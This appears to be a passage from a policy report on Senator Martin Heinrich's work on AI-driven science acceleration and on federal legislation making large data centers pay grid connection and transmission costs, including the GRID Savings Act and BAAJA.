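As a member of the Appropriations Committee, Heinrich has some say in Genesis's funding, but he does not seem to have taken a public position on how much it should get. His only known comment on the program is brief praise at the April 2026 hearing, which his office reported. That comment did not address the risk that money for Genesis would come out of other research.

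### Heinrich's own plan for faster science

Heinrich has been much more specific about his own project, the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP). He and Mike Rounds started it in 2025, months before Trump's order, and asked the public for ideas. It aims to make American science ten times faster by 2030, according to *American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP)*, from Heinrich's office. This is far more ambitious than the Genesis goal, since multiplying something by ten in five years takes growth of about 58% a year, while doubling it in ten years takes about 7%. But Heinrich and Rounds do not explain how they would measure the speed of science.

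The plan has five parts, which the senators call pillars:

- **Data:** The country should have the world's largest collection of scientific data, in a form that AI can use.
- **Computing:** American researchers should have access to the world's largest supply of advanced computers, with the networks and energy to run them.
- **AI:** Scientists should have AI assistants that take over routine tasks.
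- **Collaboration:** People from different fields and parts of the country should find it easier to work together.
- **Process:** Regulators should simplify their procedures and use automated testing, so that vaccines and treatments reach the market in "weeks or months rather than years."

The first three closely resemble FASST and Genesis. The project's description does not mention the national laboratories or give DOE a role, though the laboratories would be an obvious place to do much of the work. It also names no budget or bill. The project's New Mexico supporters are universities, companies and other local groups.

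The description also says the United States will "set the stage" for the responsible development and use of artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work. It says this technology will eventually bring Americans "unparalleled opportunities," but not what responsible development would require. The Manchin–Murkowski bill was more careful because it named specific dangers and required DOE to study them.

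Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House science office for part of 2022, objected to the project in the journal *Science* in June 2025. She argued that faster science is not necessarily better science. A laboratory that produces ten times as many papers helps no one if other researchers can't reproduce the results.

Heinrich and Rounds partly anticipated this. They want new products to exceed today's standards of safety and effectiveness, and AI to do routine work so that scientists have more time to think. Many research organizations agree with their aim, and Heinrich's office lists the Association of American Universities, the Federation of American Scientists and IFP among the supporters. The list also includes OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several chip companies, which would profit from more public spending on AI and computers. But groups that worry about AI's dangers, such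 as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, are on it too.

Nelson's objection is strongest against the vaccine target. AI may help researchers find a promising vaccine in days, but they still have to give it to thousands of people and wait to see who falls ill. Even with enormous funding and the urgency of a pandemic, the first American authorization of a COVID-19 vaccine came about 11 months after the virus's genome was published. The objection is weaker against the data and computing parts of the plan, because waiting months for supercomputer time does not improve a chemist's work.

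### Sharing computers through the CREATE AI Act

Heinrich's CREATE AI Act would address that wait. It would put the National AI Research Resource under the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research. Researchers, teachers and students at American universities could apply to use the resource's computers, datasets and AI tools, as could people at nonprofits, federal agencies and some small companies with federal research grants.

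NSF has run a trial version since January 2024, and DOE has contributed to it. Fu told the Senate hearing that DOE had kept Oak Ridge's older Summit supercomputer running longer than planned so these researchers could use it. Gleason said that many had signed up. His laboratory's specialists helped them, as scientists new to a supercomputer can easily waste much of their allotted time.

Manchin worried at the same hearing that NSF was duplicating what DOE already did. Fu and Gleason replied that the two agencies do different jobs. NSF gives many students and academics access to tools and training, while DOE builds the biggest machines and uses them for problems that need large teams. The agencies do overlap in offering computer time to outside researchers, but few university scientists can get time on DOE's largest machines.

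## Who pays for the electricity that AI data centers need

From late 2025, Heinrich pressed increasingly hard for data centers to pay for connecting to the grid. After the Energy Department asked FERC to take charge of connecting very large users to the interstate grid, he and Mike Lee wrote to the commission in November 2025 in support of FERC taking up the issue. Heinrich wanted costs divided so that "households aren’t left covering the increased demand from large new energy users," according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Lee Back DOE Proposal Requiring FERC Action on Large-Load Grid Connections* (2025). Lee also put affordability first, but he added that FERC must respect the states' authority over how customers connect. Heinrich's later bill would take much of that authority from the states for the largest users.

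### Why electricity bills are rising

Heinrich gave his fullest explanation of rising bills at a committee hearing on March 26, 2026. Heinrich, whose father worked on power lines for decades, called the grid "deeply personal." He said that demand from data centers, factories and electrification was growing much faster than cheap new power plants could connect, and that bills had risen by as much as 13% since President Trump took office. He gave no source for the 13% in his statement, which appears in the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Ranking Member Heinrich Offers Solutions to Energy Affordability Crisis* (2026), and "as much as" implies that many customers had smaller increases.

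DOE has estimated that data centers used about 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and could use between 6.7% and 12% by 2028 (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*). The high end of that range is nearly triple their 2023 share.

Heinrich also blamed the administration, accusing it of propping up uneconomic coal plants, stalling 116 gigawatts of new capacity, canceling clean energy projects and starting a war with Iran that raised oil and gas prices. Lee blames a permitting system that "takes too long" and "costs too much," a problem much older than the Trump administration. Both explanations can be true, and both men think the country builds too little. Heinrich's own experience supports Lee's point, since he told the March hearing that one transmission line he had worked on between regions took 17 years to get its approvals.

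At the same hearing, Heinrich asked whether it would be efficient for every data center to have its own generator. Liza Reed of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, said the companies should have that option, but that when more large customers share a grid, more people help pay for it, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Questions Experts on the Power Grid* (2026).

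Heinrich also thought flexible demand would help. Utilities build the grid for the few hours a year when demand is highest, so much of its capacity is unused the rest of the time. He cited a study that found the grid could handle 126 gigawatts of new demand if large users gave up about 1% of their electricity when the grid was under strain.

### Connecting power plants faster

On July 16, 2026, Heinrich published a plan called Grid for Growth. The plan would connect power plants that are ready, get more out of existing lines, and make the largest new users pay for the grid investments they need. He also introduced an accompanying bill, the Grid Connection and Congestion Management Act, which EESI's *July 13 18 Roundup* (2026) lists as S. 5008.

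Before a new power plant connects, engineers usually check whether the grid can carry its output even when the lines are heavily loaded. If it can't, the developer may have to wait years for upgrades. Heinrich's bill would require regional grid operators to offer a faster way to connect to plants that agree to cut their output on request. A solar farm could then connect before the utility built a new line, but it would lose some sales on sunny afternoons when the existing lines were full.

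Texas already uses this approach. Chaz Teplin of RMI, an energy research group that endorsed the bill, credited it with helping Texas add more power plants and more demand than any other region. The solar industry's trade association, whose members would be among those who benefit most, also endorsed the bill.

Some of the figures behind the plan should be read with caution. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation and Grid Initiative Aimed at Delivering Cheap, Reliable Power* (2026) describes more than 2,000 gigawatts of projects waiting to connect as "more than twice" the country's existing capacity. Heinrich's description in March, "nearly double," is closer, since the United States has roughly 1,300 gigawatts. Many of these projects would never open, because developers often file speculative requests.

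The release also reports that connecting a tenth of the projects waiting in the PJM region would have saved customers $3.5 billion, or 22%, which implies a total cost of about $16 billion. PJM's customers pay far more than that for electricity in a year, but the total is close to the cost of the region's July 2025 capacity auction, in which the operator pays power plants to be available. The 22% therefore appears to be a saving on that cost alone, and a household's bill would have fallen by a much smaller percentage.

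The average connection cost rose from $225 per kilowatt in 2017 to $422, so a developer with a 100-megawatt plant would now pay about $42 million instead of $22.5 million.

### How the GRID Savings Act would work

The third part of the plan became a bill on August 3. In March the White House had persuaded large technology companies to sign a "ratepayer protection pledge" to cover their own power and transmission costs. The pledge later grew from seven signatories to 200, including utilities and Republican governors, but it was voluntary, according to Latitude Media. "Pledges are great, but show me the reality," Heinrich told Siegel.

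Heinrich modeled his bill on the connection rules that new power plants have followed for two decades, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Introduces Legislation to Ensure Large Users of Electricity Pay* (2026). The bill would apply similar rules to very large electricity customers.

The definition in the U.S. Senate's *GRID Savings Act of 2026* (2026) covers new or expanded nonresidential users that need at least 150 megawatts through a single grid connection. If a company builds two 80-megawatt data centers side by side on the same connection, they count as one 160-megawatt user, even if the second opens years later. A company also can't get under the threshold by building its own generator, because the bill counts the site's full demand.

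FERC would gain authority over how these users connect to interstate transmission lines and would have a year to write a national rule. In June 2026, it declined to claim that authority and told grid operators to justify or fix their own rules. Heinrich called this a good first step. A clear instruction from Congress would give FERC a stronger legal basis to act, though states might still dispute the limits of its authority.

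FERC's rule would have to set deadlines for engineering studies and require companies to show that their projects are ready. Proof of readiness matters because a company may ask several utilities to supply the same data center, and each request adds to engineers' work and makes planning less certain for others. The studies would also have to offer reasonable alternatives, with estimated costs and dates. For example, a company might connect in phases, or connect sooner if it agreed to use less power when demand is high.

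The bill divides the costs according to who uses the equipment:

- **Equipment for one customer:** The company pays the full cost of facilities that serve only its site, such as a line to the gate.
- **Shared upgrades:** The company pays for upgrades to the wider transmission system, but gets credits for them against its later transmission charges.

Suppose a data center needs a $5 million line of its own and $50 million of shared upgrades. The company provides the full $55 million and gets back only the $50 million, as credits against its transmission charges. If it would normally owe $10 million a year in those charges, the credits cover its first five years, ignoring interest. The utility can then collect the cost of the shared upgrades through the rates that all its transmission customers pay, including the data center.

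This is an important limit on Heinrich's principle that the company causing an expense "should pay for it." The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act Section-by-Section* mentions that large users would pay up front for shared upgrades but leaves out the credits. FERC could make the final rule tougher, because the bill lets it adapt the power-plant rules, and some regions already make power plants bear more of these costs permanently.

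Even with the credits, households would be much better protected if a project failed, because the company would have to provide a deposit or other financial security to cover costs the utility could not otherwise recover. FERC and state regulators would also see the estimated and final costs and who was paying them, which would make an unfair division easier to challenge.

The bill would let companies pay for part of a larger regional transmission line in exchange for a right to use it. Their payments would reduce what other customers owe for the line.

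None of this would apply to power that stays within ERCOT, the separate Texas grid. That is a large gap, because ERCOT has more big users waiting to connect than any other U.S. grid.

### The House bill and Heinrich's objection

The House had its own bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). It starts at 100 megawatts and covers the cost of power plants and local distribution lines as well as transmission. Generation usually accounts for more of a household's electricity bill than transmission does, so the House bill addresses more of the problem. But it would only require state regulators to consider making data centers pay, and they could reject the idea.

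Only the House bill would cover a 120-megawatt data center. The state would have to consider charging the data center for the power plants and lines it needed. Both bills would cover a 200-megawatt data center. Heinrich's bill would impose binding rules on its transmission connection, but would leave the cost of generation and local lines to other regulators.

Many states have already gone further than the House bill would require. Latitude Media counted 18 states with special rates for data centers in effect or approved, half with Democratic governors and half with Republican ones. None of those rates starts above 100 megawatts, and the median threshold is 50 megawatts. The 120-megawatt data center would be large enough to fall under the special rate in any of those states.

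The Office of Sen. Jon Husted (2026) announced a Senate version in July. Husted, an Ohio Republican, argued that the country could build the energy supply it needs for AI "without passing the costs on to working families and small businesses." In September the House passed its bill 417 to 3.

Republicans tried to pass the bill in the Senate on September 17 by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and Heinrich blocked it. He said that Congress should go beyond voluntary pledges and advice to the states and pass "real legislation with real teeth," according to News Radio 690 KTSM's *Democrat Blocks Bill On Data Center Electricity Costs* (2026). He asked the Senate to pass the GRID Savings Act instead, but Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected. Husted pointed to the House bill's support in both parties, called it a shame to miss the chance before the midterm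 elections, and promised to try again.

Heinrich was right that the House bill would not have forced any state to act. That alone is a weak reason to block it, because Congress could have passed it and still adopted binding rules later. A better defense is that Congress might have dropped the issue after passing a popular but nonbinding law. Heinrich was also negotiating a stronger measure with Lee, and they introduced it 13 days later.

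### The data-center rule in the permitting law

The stronger measure was in the permitting bill, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA). As introduced on September 30, the bill required data centers to pay all their associated transmission costs, according to the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich Outlines How Bipartisan American Affordability & Jobs Act Will Deliver*. The bill also included several ideas from Grid for Growth, such as better planning of lines between regions, technology that gets more out of existing lines, and automated systems to connect new power plants faster.

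The four sponsors released an amended version on November 7. They described the changes as clarifying and technical, and Heinrich said he had used suggestions from tribes and New Mexicans. Edwards, drawing on Heinrich's November fact sheet, reported three main provisions on data centers. Federal regulators must require large data centers to pay for their electricity and the grid upgrades they need. States can use the revenue to lower rates for existing customers. Utilities must report their sales to data centers separately, which should make it easier to see who is driving up costs.

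BAAJA goes further than August's GRID Savings Act in one respect, because that bill dealt only with connections and transmission. But the GRID Savings Act applied to any very large nonresidential user, such as a factory, while Heinrich and his cosponsors present the BAAJA rule as one for data centers.

The Senate passed BAAJA on November 19 by 62 votes to 33. Fifteen Democrats voted for it, and about twice as many members of Heinrich's caucus voted against it. Mike Rounds, his partner on the science acceleration project, was one of two Republicans who opposed it. The House passed it on December 1 by 249 to 176, with support from 46 Democrats (Blum, 2026, *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*). Trump signed it two days later at the Interior Department (Portuondo, 2026, *Trump signs permitting bill into law*).

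Citing the consultancy Grid Strategies, Heinrich's office estimated that under the law data centers would pay about $55 billion toward transmission costs over ten years, about $35 billion more than under the previous policy. Committee Democrats also estimated that the legislation would lower electricity bills by $50 to $78 a year, according to the title of an earlier release listed beneath the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *Heinrich, Whitehouse, Capito, Lee Release Substitute Amendment* (2026).

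The extra payments from data centers, $3.5 billion a year, cannot account for most of that saving. Split among about 130 million American households, they would come to $27 a year each, even if businesses got nothing. Households use a little over a third of the country's electricity, so a proportional share would be nearer $10 each. The rest of the estimated saving would have to come from other effects, such as cheaper power from new plants and lines, which depend on what companies build and how quickly.

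J. Mijin Cha of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Kevin Kircher of Purdue University were more skeptical. In *BAAJA Data Center Provisions Have Few Affordability Benefits* (2026), a memo to congressional staff a week before the Senate vote, they argued that the bill would speed up data center construction with "little or no affordability benefit." Their objection has merit because the law could increase demand for power faster than new supply arrives.

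Environmental groups had wider objections. The Sierra Club opposed the bill's limits on lawsuits and its help for fossil fuels, and Allie Rosenbluth of Oil Change International called it "a massive giveaway to the data center industry." Catherine Cortez Masto, a Nevada Democrat, voted against it because she thought it undermined tribal sovereignty. Sheldon Whitehouse, who wrote the bill with Heinrich, hoped it would produce more renewable energy. But the Trump administration, which has shown little enthusiasm for that goal, will carry out the law for the first two years.

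### Moratoriums and water

Some Democrats would rather stop data centers than make them pay for their electricity. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said in the summer of 2026 that he would consider pushing for a moratorium on data centers if Congress could not pass federal safeguards. Heinrich disagreed, telling Siegel that a moratorium would push data centers to "the places with the lowest standards," probably communities with the least power to resist them.

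This is a good argument against a ban by one town or state, since a company can often build across the border. It is weaker against a national moratorium, because companies could then build only abroad. The two men also disagree less than it first appears, because Pallone presented a moratorium as a fallback. BAAJA's rule on electricity costs is one of the safeguards he might want, but it doesn't address noise or water.

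"Water is going to be a giant issue in my state," Heinrich said. He also wanted data centers to use the latest water-saving technology, be open about what they are asking for and bring economic value to the places where they build. The GRID Savings Act contains no rules on any of this, but BAAJA creates a program to give local governments technical advice on data centers, which could help a small town negotiate with a large company.

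The New Mexico project Heinrich cites most often is SunZia, a power line he spent years helping to get permitted. It now delivers up to 3,650 megawatts across the Southwest. That would be enough for two dozen data centers at his bill's 150-megawatt threshold, if the line always ran at full capacity.
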